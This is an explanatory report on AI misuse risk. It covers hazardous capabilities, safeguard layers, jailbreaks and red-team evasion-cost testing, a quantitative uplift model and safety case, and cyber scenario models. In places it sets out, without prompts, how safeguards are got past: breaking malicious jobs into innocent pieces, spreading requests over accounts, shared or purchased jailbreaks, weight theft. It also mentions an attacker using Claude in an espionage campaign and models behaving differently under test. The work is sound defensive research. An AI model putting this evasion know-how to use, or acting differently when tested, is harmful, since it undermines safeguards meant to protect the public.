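# How Misuse Safeguards and Dangerous AI Capabilities Combine into Risk

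## What hazardous capabilities and misuse safeguards are, and why they must be judged together

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI model to cause harm, against the wishes of the company that developed it. The worry is mostly about large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a hacker who uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure. It treats harm that a model causes of its own accord as a separate problem.

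Misuse risk depends on how much harm a model could help cause and on how hard it is for a malicious user to get that help. Developers usually test these separately, but neither result alone is enough to estimate the risk.

### Hazardous capabilities and uplift

A hazardous capability is something a model can do that would materially help a person cause severe harm. The clearest current case in cyber-offence is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. In expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer.

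A comparable capability in biology is troubleshooting, where the model explains why someone's laboratory work with a dangerous pathogen keeps failing, as an experienced colleague would. Medicine needs the same knowledge. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, notes that training data on pathogens lets a model assist with vaccine development but could also help a malicious person modify a pathogen. Removing all of this data would make the model much less useful for legitimate science, so developers tend to leave the knowledge in capable models and try to control who can access it.

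Uplift is how much a model increases an attacker's chance of success, or the expected harm, compared with what the attacker could do without it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the basic experiment, an uplift study, as an evaluation of how people perform a task with and without AI assistance. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a weapons uplift study in which non-experts draw up attack plans, some with the model and some without, and subject experts grade the plans so that researchers can compare the groups. That paper interprets developers' own safety frameworks as requiring such a study to show that the model enables reliable production and deployment of a weapon, and that the uplift is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Studies that stop at plans have a real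 weakness, because a well-graded plan is still some way from a working weapon.

In addition to the success rate per attempt, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) counts how many attacks an attacker can launch and the size and defences of the victims within reach. A model that leaves the success rate of a single fraud unchanged could still increase the harm by letting a gang run fifty frauds at once.

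Uplift is measured from a baseline, which is what an attacker can already achieve with other tools. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* uses attackers who have little or no AI. A stricter comparison includes every other AI model the attacker could use, and the choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Suppose an attempt succeeds 1% of the time with no AI, 4% with a model that anyone can download, and 5% with a new commercial model. The new model's uplift is four percentage points over the baseline without AI, but one point over what is already available. The one-point figure is more relevant to deciding whether to release the new model, though it makes the industry look better than it should because every developer can point to the others' models.

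### What each layer of safeguards acts on

A misuse safeguard is any measure that keeps a malicious user from obtaining a hazardous capability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* groups safeguards by function. Some stop users with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep threat actors from accessing it, and some maintain the other safeguards, for example by regularly fixing newly found vulnerabilities.

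Refusal training acts on the model itself, using examples and feedback to teach it to decline harmful requests. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves its knowledge in place, so the protection can be shallow. The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which further training on a few dozen harmful examples undid the protection. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this kind of training as the first line of defence, but not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse.

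Classifiers are automated systems, separate from the model, that screen the traffic between it and the user. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement. An input classifier rejects harmful requests before they reach the model, and an output classifier reads the request and the answer together and blocks the answer if it is dangerous. Both log the incident. Some newer classifiers, called probes, read the model's internal computations instead of its text, which takes less compute. With any of these classifiers, a setting strict enough to catch most abuse also blocks harmless work. They also tend to miss attackers who break a malicious job into innocent-looking pieces or spread it over several accounts.

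Account monitoring covers part of that blind spot, because it acts on a user's behaviour over time. The hypothetical developer that Clymer and colleagues describe suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. A human reviews the worst cases and reports them to the authorities. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Identity checks link an account to a person, and without them a banned user can open another account.

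A developer can also limit who reaches a capability. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers first, then widen access through a programme for defenders. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are likewise one model with two levels of safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum points out that vetting can still fail, because someone else can gain access through a trusted user with poor security.

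All of these safeguards depend on the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on private machines, where no classifier, ban or identity check applies, and can then train away its refusals. Shah and colleagues recommend limiting how many people can access the weights unilaterally, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists encryption of Astra's checkpoints, the saved copies of the model, among its precautions. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer gives up control of the safeguards on the day of release.

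GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey of current practice, adds filtering training data, which lowers the capability itself. The Frontier Model Forum's report found that developers rely more on measures that apply after deployment, because they can implement and assess those more reliably.

Most developers stack several layers of safeguards, an approach called defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, with each slice covering the holes in the one before it. Extra layers help to the extent that their weaknesses differ. If one way of disguising a request fools both the refusal training and the classifiers, two layers give little more protection than one.

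### How safeguards fail, and how testers measure it

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail to block a prohibited answer. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most prohibited requests in a domain. It is much more useful to an attacker because a serious project involves many questions, and finding a new jailbreak for each would be slow. Definitions of "universal" vary. Clymer and colleagues require a method that turns any question into one the model answers as fully as it would without restrictions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the testing organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one domain. A technique that fails on a fifth of the requests in a domain would meet FAR.AI's definition but not the stricter one.

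That 75% is an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, that obtain a prohibited answer in a test. OpenAI instead reports the share refused. On its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%, so 8.5% and 41% got past the model's refusals. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give roughly a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and other safeguards may catch the user before the tenth, but the calculation shows why a low success rate protects more when an effective ban limits the number of attempts.

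Evasion cost is the time, money or skill an attacker must spend to get past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues measure it with a red team, people the developer pays to defeat the safeguards so it can fix the weaknesses. Each member's result is a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. Each answer gets a grade from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's), so that a vague reply doesn't count as a full success.

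In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which conducts audits for Congress, reported on covert tests of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the office's investigators obtained usable attack information from every platform in under 12 hours, despite refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. The office acknowledged that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the platforms, and said that the time would vary with the topic and the user's experience. Because the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own expertise, the result is better evidence of how much effort it takes to evade safeguards than of uplift.

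What remains after all of this is residual risk, the risk with the safeguards in place.

### Why a jailbreak's importance depends on the model behind it

How much a safeguard failure matters depends on what it exposes and how much of that the attacker could not have got elsewhere. Business Standard's *Explained*, a newspaper guide to jailbreaks, likewise says the risk depends on what the attacker can get the model to do afterwards. Four simplified cases show how safeguards and capabilities combine.

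| | Weak safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak capability** | Low risk. Jailbreaks are cheap, and they yield little that a search engine or an older model would not. | Low risk. The safeguards add almost no protection and may obstruct legitimate users. |
| **Strong capability** | High risk. A cheap jailbreak gives many people help that they could not get elsewhere. | Risk depends on how long the safeguards hold, and against whom. It can rise quickly if somebody finds a universal jailbreak. |

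News of a jailbreak usually leaves out the information needed to place it in this table. A technique that gets past a model's safeguards in ten minutes is embarrassing for the developer in the top row and dangerous in the bottom one. It is also easy to misjudge risk by looking only at capability, since a very capable model with excellent safeguards may pose less risk on a given day than a moderately capable one with none. A model can also change rows while its safeguards stay the same, because a later version may be more capable.

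The bottom right-hand case also depends on the baseline. Timm and colleagues warn that attackers stopped by one model's safeguards can look for another model that will help them. If an equally capable model with poor safeguards is available, strong safeguards on the first model prevent less harm than its test results suggest. They prevent a great deal of harm when the first model is much more capable than any other available model.

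### Two arguments that the risk is low

Developers increasingly set out their reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. For misuse, Shah and colleagues describe an argument from inability and an argument from safeguards.

The inability argument is that the model could not provide dangerous help even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies it to cyberattacks. The developer identifies the least demanding ways the model could do harm, such as raising a technically minded non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, and tests the model on tasks that represent them. A model that fails these tasks probably cannot help with more demanding attacks either. Jailbreaks hardly matter if the argument holds, but it can fail because the tasks may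 not represent real attacks well.

A developer can no longer use the inability argument once its model crosses a capability threshold, the level of hazardous capability at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Clymer and colleagues start from this situation, in which capability tests have confirmed that the pre-mitigation model, the version without safeguards, gives meaningful uplift. The inability argument is a claim about that version, so improving the safeguards cannot make it true. A developer may also be unsure whether a model has crossed the threshold, as OpenAI was when it said only that Astra might reach its highest cyber level. The inability argument is then unproven rather than false, which is still not enough to justify a release.

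From there the case depends on the post-mitigation model, which is the same model with its safeguards on. The developer has to show that the test requests resemble what real attackers would ask, that the red team is at least as able and motivated as those attackers, and that the safeguards in the test match the ones in use. It must also keep checking after release, when many more people can look for weaknesses and one of them may publish a jailbreak that works for everybody. Clymer and colleagues concede that the argument is difficult to make when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave open how to handle attacks that unfold faster than a developer can respond. According to Shah and colleagues, red teams can already measure how hard a capability is to reach, but more research is needed to relate that difficulty to overall risk.

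### Novices, skilled criminals and states

Any estimate of how hard safeguards are to evade depends on who is trying to evade them. Clymer and colleagues build their case around novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Timm and colleagues cite misuse by a wider range of actors: individuals who planned shootings and bombings alone, terrorist groups, and states that conducted cyberattacks.

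Every layer of safeguards is a serious obstacle for a novice. A refusal may end the attempt, a ban takes away an account that is hard to replace, and learning to jailbreak a well-defended model could take more time than the model's help would save. Novices also gain the most from an expert assistant, which is why biological risk assessments concentrate on them.

The same obstacles hinder a skilled criminal less, because evading controls is already part of the job and stolen identities are an option. Red teams cannot legally try some of these methods, so Clymer and colleagues have experts estimate how much easier the methods would make it to get around bans. The criminal also has less to learn from the model and may want it mainly for speed and volume. A state has its own specialists and can try to steal the model's weights, which would bypass every other safeguard. Classifiers and account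 bans therefore hinder a state very little, and protection depends mostly on weight security.

Jailbreaks can spread from one group to another because people can sell or publish them. An expert may spend three weeks finding one that a novice then copies in a minute. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by having their hypothetical developer buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price drops below what a novice might conceivably pay. A novice can find a jailbreak or obtain someone else's, whichever is easier, so a test that covers only novices' own attempts to find one will overestimate how hard it is for them to evade safeguards.

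## A model of risk based on the attacker's time and effort

Suppose a red team finds that a novice would need fifty days to get past a model's safeguards often enough for the answers to be useful. Whether fifty days is enough protection depends on how long the attack would take without the model, how much of that time the model saves, and how long people who attempt such attacks keep going. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues published an "uplift model" that combines these quantities to estimate expected harm per year. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) worked on it with the non-profit Redwood Research, the research programme MATS and MIT. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the uplift model as one way to get from safeguard tests to deployment decisions. Other developers would have to adapt it to their own thresholds and threats.

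### From red-team hours to expected harm

The model covers one route to harm at a time. An attempt is any case in which a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by that route. Several of the paper's definitions mention making a pathogen, which is the kind of slow project the model suits best.

| Input | Meaning | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Attempts per year | Experts on the threat |
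| $D$ | Expected damage per successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
| $f_T(t)$ | How the time that attackers will invest varies among them | Experts on the threat |
| $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ | Chance of success after time $t$ without the assistant | Experts on the threat |
| $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ | Chance of success after time $t$ with the unguarded assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| $Q$ | Harmful requests a novice makes per day to the unguarded assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
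| $E(r)$ | Total time spent evading safeguards to get $r$ requests answered | Red team |

To find the risk, take each length of time an attacker might invest, multiply the share of attackers who invest that much by their chance of success, and add up the results. The total is the average chance of success per attempt. Multiplying it by the number of attempts and the damage per success gives expected damage per year, first without the assistant and then with the guarded one:

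$$R_{\text{none}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

$$R_{\text{post}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

The uplift is the difference between them:

$$U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$$

The paper's formula for the case without AI (equation 2) has $p_{\text{pre}}$ inside the integral, where the definitions imply $p_{\text{none}}$. This is almost certainly a misprint. As printed, the formula would make uplift a comparison of the guarded assistant with the unguarded one, so uplift could never be positive.

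Nobody can observe $p_{\text{post}}$ directly, so Clymer and colleagues derive it from the unguarded curve. Their equation 4 is the centre of the model:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

An attacker who needs $r$ answers from an unguarded assistant gets them after $r/Q$ days. Evading safeguards adds $E(r)$ days, but the attacker ends up with the same answers and so the same chance of success. Each point on the curve of success probability over time therefore moves right by $E(r)$ and stays at the same height, but more people give up before they reach it.

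The time and effort needed to evade the safeguards is the only input that comes from testing them, and account bans complicate the test. If the developer banned its red team's accounts, the testers would spend their time opening new ones instead of looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues therefore leave the accounts open, tell testers when the system would have banned them, and add time to their scores. A separate team measures how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks. AISI did something similar in 2025 when it tested OpenAI's biological safeguards with account bans switched off. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), by the end of that work a universal jailbreak took so many flagged attempts to develop that a real attacker would probably have lost the account. In the uplift model, each lost account would add days to the time an attacker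 needs.

The rules of the test affect the estimate too. A tester who already knows the correct answer has an easier job, because they can tell when the model's reply is wrong. Clymer and colleagues keep the answers secret but let testers submit answers as often as every five minutes without penalty. Real novices could lose weeks by acting on a wrong answer, so this rule probably makes the test underestimate the effort needed to evade the safeguards. Underestimating that effort is safer than overestimating it.

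Some testers will also run out of time before they find a jailbreak, so their results give only a lower limit on the time and effort needed. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) models the time to the first jailbreak with survival analysis, the statistical methods that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive when a trial ends.

### An invented example

The numbers here are invented to show how the model behaves. They do not estimate any real threat.

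Ten novices a year begin a project. Each has a 10% chance of causing the harm if they finish the work and no chance if they give up first. Their persistence follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 50 days, so about 37% are still working after 50 days, 14% after 100 and 5% after 150. The work takes 300 days without AI and 100 days with an unguarded model.

If everybody finished, ten attempts at 10% each would make one expected success a year. The actual figure is therefore the share of people who last long enough. If the project takes $d$ days in total, including evasion, then:

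$$\text{expected successes per year} = 10 \times 0.1 \times e^{-d/50} = e^{-d/50}$$

Suppose the novice needs 100 answers, can use one a day, and spends half a day getting each one past the safeguards. In equation 4, $r/Q$ is then 100 days and $E(r)$ is 50 days, so the novice has the same chance of success by day 150 as they would have had by day 100 without safeguards.

| Case | Work (days) | Evasion (days) | Total (days) | Expected successes per year | Uplift |
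|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 300 | none | 300 | 0.0025 | none |
| Model without safeguards | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.135 | 0.133 |
| Same model, moderate safeguards | 100 | 50 | 150 | 0.050 | 0.047 |
| Same model, strong safeguards | 100 | 150 | 250 | 0.0067 | 0.0043 |
| Same model, very strong safeguards | 100 | 200 | 300 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Stronger model, moderate safeguards | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0.135 | 0.133 |
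| Stronger model, improved safeguards | 50 | 100 | 150 | 0.050 | 0.047 |
| Stronger model, shared universal jailbreak | 50 | about 0 | 50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The moderate safeguards prevent 63% of the successes that the unguarded model would allow, but there are still twenty times as many successes as there would be with no AI.

When the developer releases a stronger model that cuts the work to 50 days, the same safeguards leave as much risk as the older model posed without any. A red team would report that evading the safeguards takes 50 days on both models, and might reasonably conclude that nothing had changed. To reduce successes from 0.135 to 0.050, the developer has to make evasion take 50 days longer. In this example, the developer must add a day of evasion time for each day that a better model saves the attacker.

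Uplift falls to zero when evasion takes as much time as the model saves, which is 200 days for the first model and 250 for the stronger one. Beyond that point the equations give negative uplift, which would mean the assistant leaves attackers worse off. Some attackers might waste months on it, but most would presumably go back to working without it, which takes 300 days, so it is better to treat uplift as zero.

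A universal jailbreak can restore the uplift overnight. If someone publishes one that any novice can copy, evading the safeguards takes almost no time, and expected successes on the first model rise from 0.0025 to 0.135, even if evasion took 200 days before the jailbreak was published.

An average evasion time can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose safeguards take 150 days to evade in two years out of three and no time in the third, because a jailbreak circulates all that year. The average is 100 days, and safeguards that always took 100 days to evade would allow 0.018 successes a year. But these safeguards allow an average of 0.050 a year, the same as safeguards that always take 50 days. Clymer and colleagues define $E(r)$ as a random quantity, but a developer who puts only its average into equation 4 loses the spread of possible values.

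A developer can also start from the risk it will accept and use the risk model to calculate how long its safeguards must delay an attacker. If each success did a billion dollars of damage and the developer's limit were ten million dollars of added expected damage a year, uplift would have to stay below 0.01 successes a year. Evading the safeguards would then have to take an attacker about 119 days for the first AI model and 169 for the stronger one. A red team can test a requirement stated in days far more easily than one stated in expected damage.

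Other protections, such as hardening critical infrastructure or improving the response to an outbreak, lower the chance of success or the damage per success, though they don't make a jailbreak any slower. In the example, halving the 10% chance of success would reduce risk as much as adding 35 days to the time the attacker needs to evade the safeguards.

### A sudden failure and the time to respond

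Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens when safeguards fail after release. They start attempts at random times during the deployment, follow each one along the guarded success curve, and make a universal jailbreak available on a chosen date. Every attacker then progresses as fast as they would without safeguards. For example, someone who has reached a 2% chance of success moves to the point on the unguarded curve where the chance is also 2%, and continues from there. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't bring in new attackers.

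Averaged over many runs with example settings, the risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak. The hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month by repairing the safeguards or, if that fails, restricting access. That would leave two months to spare. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary, and a real developer would have to justify its own figure.

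The printed pseudo-code for the simulation seems to double-count progress made before the jailbreak. If the published curve came from the same code, it would overstate the risk after a jailbreak, and the true delay would be longer than three months.

The delay exists because the project is slow. In the invented example, a novice who starts on the day the jailbreak appears gets 30 answers in the month before the developer repairs the safeguards. The other 70 answers then take a day and a half each, so the whole project lasts 135 days instead of 150. Ten such people would produce 0.067 expected successes instead of 0.050, but the safeguards would still provide most of their original protection.

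The same response barely helps against a harm that takes five days of work with the model, because anyone who starts in the first 25 days of the month has time to finish. With the same ten attempts a year, that month yields about 0.06 expected successes, more than the slow project yields in a full year behind the moderate safeguards.

Cyberattacks can be even faster. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives timings for an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and two to six hours to extract a database. Anthropic spent the ten days after detection investigating the operation's extent and banned accounts as it identified them. Ten days would be a quick response to someone trying to grow a pathogen, but it is long enough for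 40 six-hour database extractions in a row, and this group ran several intrusions at once.

Developers can sometimes repair a flaw much faster than that. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI to test ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer, and found two vulnerabilities. OpenAI fixed both within one business day of the report. They could have let an outsider take over a user's session, so they were failures of product security rather than misuse safeguards. Work on biological safeguards was slower. AISI and OpenAI met about once a week as they tested and repaired them.

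The testers in both of those efforts cooperated and told the developer what they had found, but a criminal who finds a jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret. Clymer and colleagues count their one month from when the developer identifies the rising risk, but the three months to the threshold from when the jailbreak appears. Detection time therefore matters as much as repair time, and a jailbreak that circulates privately for two months before the developer notices it uses up the entire margin.

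Repair can also take many rounds. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that a developer will eventually close every hole in a finite set, provided that testing always has some chance of finding each open hole, the repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. To be confident that no hole is left, it is enough to run this many rounds of testing and repair:

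$$\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

Here $N$ is the number of holes, $\epsilon$ is the minimum chance of finding a given open hole in one round, and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance that at least one remains. With 1,000 holes and both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ at 5%, the formula gives 199 rounds, which is nearly four years at one round a week or six and a half months at one a day. This is an upper limit, and a repair that blocks a whole family of related attacks can shorten the wait considerably. But if new kinds of attack keep becoming possible, for example because the model accepts longer conversations, some hole may always be open even if the developer eventually closes each one. Reports of real incidents help with future attacks, but they arrive after the first harm.

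### Testing the six assumptions

The uplift model makes six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

The two-week minimum for an attempt is reasonable for a project that involves months of laboratory work, but not if a model improves enough to cut the work to ten days. The old estimate of the number of attempts leaves out people who would have given up after twelve days, and some of them could then succeed. A developer therefore has to revisit the minimum whenever capability tests show a large saving in time.

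The assumption that the number of attempts per year stays fixed is harder to defend. A capable assistant may encourage people to attempt an attack who otherwise never would have, and news of a working jailbreak may encourage more. In the example, a rise from ten attempts to thirty triples the expected successes in every row. With moderate safeguards, the expected number is then 0.15 a year, which is higher than for the model without safeguards at ten attempts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* estimates the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker separately, within a model built from the stages of an attack.

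Safeguards can also reduce the number of people who try. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds after seeing it. The defender chooses how quickly it finds holes before an attack, $m$, and how quickly it repairs them after a compromise, $\mu$. The attacker then decides how much effort to spend searching, given the value $v$ of each day that a hole stays usable, the productivity $r$ of the search and its cost $c$ per unit of effort. The attacker's best choice is not to search at all once:

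$$m\mu \ge \frac{vr}{c}$$

Below that threshold, the chance of a compromise is one minus the square root of the fraction of the threshold that the defender has reached. For example, a defender who has reached a quarter of the threshold faces a 50% chance. Faster repair shortens a compromise, and if the attacker can adjust their effort, it also makes a compromise less likely because searching for one is less worthwhile. The model covers AI security in general and assumes a single attacker who weighs effort against gain, so it fits a criminal seeking money better than someone determined to kill people no matter how much effort it takes.

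The expected number of successful attacks is the sum of each attempt's chance of success, whether or not the attempts are linked, as long as those chances are estimated correctly. But links make successes arrive together. In a year when a universal jailbreak is circulating, all ten novices have it at once, and several successes in the same month could overwhelm an emergency response that would have coped with one. Links can also make the estimated chances wrong, since an attacker who succeeds may publish the method. A developer that relies on the expected number should therefore also check its worst plausible year.

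The assumption that AI affects risk only through time is the weakest of the six. The equations are slightly more flexible than this, because experts can draw a higher $p_{\text{pre}}$ curve if the assistant makes eventual success more likely as well as quicker. But they still hold fixed the number of attempts, the damage per success and the time people are willing to spend, and an assistant could change any of these. It might help an attacker go after larger victims, or keep a discouraged novice going by showing steady progress. If mean persistence in the example rose from 50 days to 75, the moderate safeguards would allow 0.135 successes a year, as many as the unguarded model allowed at 50 days.

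Time is also an incomplete measure of how much safeguards hinder an attacker. Timm and colleagues estimate evasion cost in dollars, as the expected spending on queries before an attacker finds a universal jailbreak. An attacker with money can buy a jailbreak instead of searching for one. Fear of a police report may stop someone who has plenty of time and money, but the time-based model can represent that fear only as made-up extra days of effort.

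Autonomous models add another difficulty because the model, rather than the attacker, may put in most of the hours. In the espionage operation, the human operators spent two to ten minutes on the task that took Claude one to four hours, and five to twenty minutes on the database extraction. A distribution of how long people will persist covers only their own time. If the model does nearly all the work, the chance that attackers will give up offers little protection, unless evading the safeguards still takes human attention.

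Clymer and colleagues also assume that attackers make the same requests to a guarded model as to an unguarded one, in the same order. A sensible attacker would drop the requests that are hardest to unlock. Suppose that in the example some questions save 150 days of work and take 10 days of evasion to unlock, while the rest save 50 days and take 100. An attacker who asks every question needs 210 days, but one who asks only the easy questions and does the rest of the work unaided needs 160, which raises expected successes from 0.015 to 0.041. The red team in the safety case is allowed to tackle requests in any order, which helps to reveal the easy ones, but equation 4 still counts the time needed to unlock all of them.

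The remaining assumption is that a novice uses a fixed number of answers a day and gains little from having more. This matters because the hypothetical developer repairs known jailbreaks every 24 hours. In the example, the novice spends half a day getting each answer because the previous day's jailbreak no longer works. If the novice could ask all 100 questions on the first day, evasion would take half a day in total and the safeguards would prevent almost nothing.

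The assumption is plausible for laboratory work, since many questions arise only when an experiment fails. In the safety case, experts judge that novices gain nothing from more than three answers a day, so during the test the developer repairs jailbreaks after every three successful requests. The assumption clearly fails for automated cyberattacks. At the peak of the espionage campaign, Anthropic recorded thousands of requests, several per second.

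### The safety case built on the model

The estimate from the uplift model is one part of a longer argument. Its top-level claim is that the assistant does not raise risk above the developer's threshold. Three claims support it:

- The assistant could add that much risk only by helping novices along the route the developer has studied.
- Risk along that route stays below the threshold as long as the developer keeps the safeguards running and follows its policies.
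- The developer will keep the safeguards in place, or improve them, for as long as the model is available.

The middle claim needs the most support. The developer has to show that its tests overestimate the risk expected one month ahead, that this forecast is below the threshold, and that it can correct a dangerous deployment within that month. Red team members earn bonuses for raising the estimated risk and hold no shares in the company, because anyone who profits from the release has a reason not to find problems.

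The case also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as it does in use. Clymer and colleagues argue that current models do not seem able to behave well in tests and differently afterwards consistently enough to pass safety testing. They cite work from 2024, so a developer would have to establish this again for a more capable model.

Several of the most important claims rest on expert judgement alone. Experts decide whether the test requests represent real attacks, whether the six assumptions are conservative, and what values to give the number of attempts and the persistence of attackers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that confidence in the top-level claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim below it, and that simple ways of combining the claims often assume, doubtfully, that they are independent. Ten independent claims, each 95% likely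 to be true, have a 60% chance of all being true. That chance is higher if the claims tend to be true or false together, but then a single mistake shared by the experts could invalidate the whole argument.

Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. One of the uncertain parameters is how long attackers persist, since almost nobody has observed people making such attempts, and it can change the results substantially. If mean persistence in the example were 100 days instead of 50, the moderate safeguards would allow 0.22 successes a year instead of 0.050, and would prevent 39% of the successes expected without safeguards instead of 63%. A developer that reports one number from such a model should also report the range.

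The usual way to handle uncertainty is to estimate cautiously, but the caution compounds when the estimates are multiplied together. A developer that doubles its best guesses for the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage gets a risk estimate eight times as high. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this conservative may "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. They leave the design of reliable but less conservative tests to future work.

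## Scenario models and expert forecasts

The uplift model suits slow projects that the attacker may abandon. Cybercrime is different because the same groups attack repeatedly, each attack may take only hours, and AI could change how many people attack, how often, how well and how profitably. A scenario model estimates each of these quantities with and without AI, then multiplies them. There is little data on any stage of something as rare as a human-caused epidemic, so researchers have also asked experts to estimate its overall probability under different assumptions about capabilities and safeguards.

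### Multiplying through an attack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the research organisation SaferAI and its collaborators calculate the expected annual loss from one kind of attack as:

$$\text{expected annual loss} = N \times A \times P \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of individuals or groups making such attacks, $A$ is the number of attempts each makes per year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the damage per success. The attacker has to complete every stage, so SaferAI calculates $P$ by multiplying the chances of completing each stage given success at the one before.

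These invented numbers for a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, show how the pieces combine:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups attacking | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 40% | 2 |
| Chance of spreading through it | 30% | 45% | 1.5 |
| Chance of locking the data | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
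| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1.25 |
| **Expected annual loss** | **$3.0 million** | **$19.4 million** | **6.5** |

No single factor more than doubles, but the expected loss rises 6.5 times. Errors also multiply, so if the modeller overestimated each of the six multiples by 20%, the true increase would be only 2.2 times.

The stages also differ in how much AI could help attackers. Attackers in the example already lock the data half the time, so perfect help at that stage could only double the loss, while perfect help with getting in could multiply it by five. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to look for such bottlenecks when they map out how someone could misuse a model.

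### SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios

SaferAI built nine of these models and published them in December 2025. It grades attackers from level 1 to level 5. Level 1 is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, level 3 is a criminal group of about ten professionals with up to $1 million, and level 5 is the most capable states on their highest-priority operations.

| Scenario | Attacker level | Effect of October 2025 AI on expected loss |
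|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | 1 | Increase, the largest of the nine |
| Data theft using purchased passwords | 2 | Increase |
| Stealing access to sell to other criminals | 2 | Increase |
| Flooding a service to shut it down | 3 | Increase |
| Ransomware against small firms | 3 | Increase |
| Ransomware against large firms | 3 | Decrease |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure | 4 | Increase |
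| Sabotage of large infrastructure | 4 | Increase |
| Espionage | 5 | Decrease |

The figures without AI come from incident data, case studies and expert review, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. To estimate the effect of AI, SaferAI uses two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. For the ransomware scenario with human experts, SaferAI chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. An expert then estimates, for example, how likely the group would be to get into the network if an AI could solve every task up to a given level of difficulty.

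An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had used Cybench in this way to estimate a single probability. Applying the method to whole attacks takes a lot of expert time. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For every quantity, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again.

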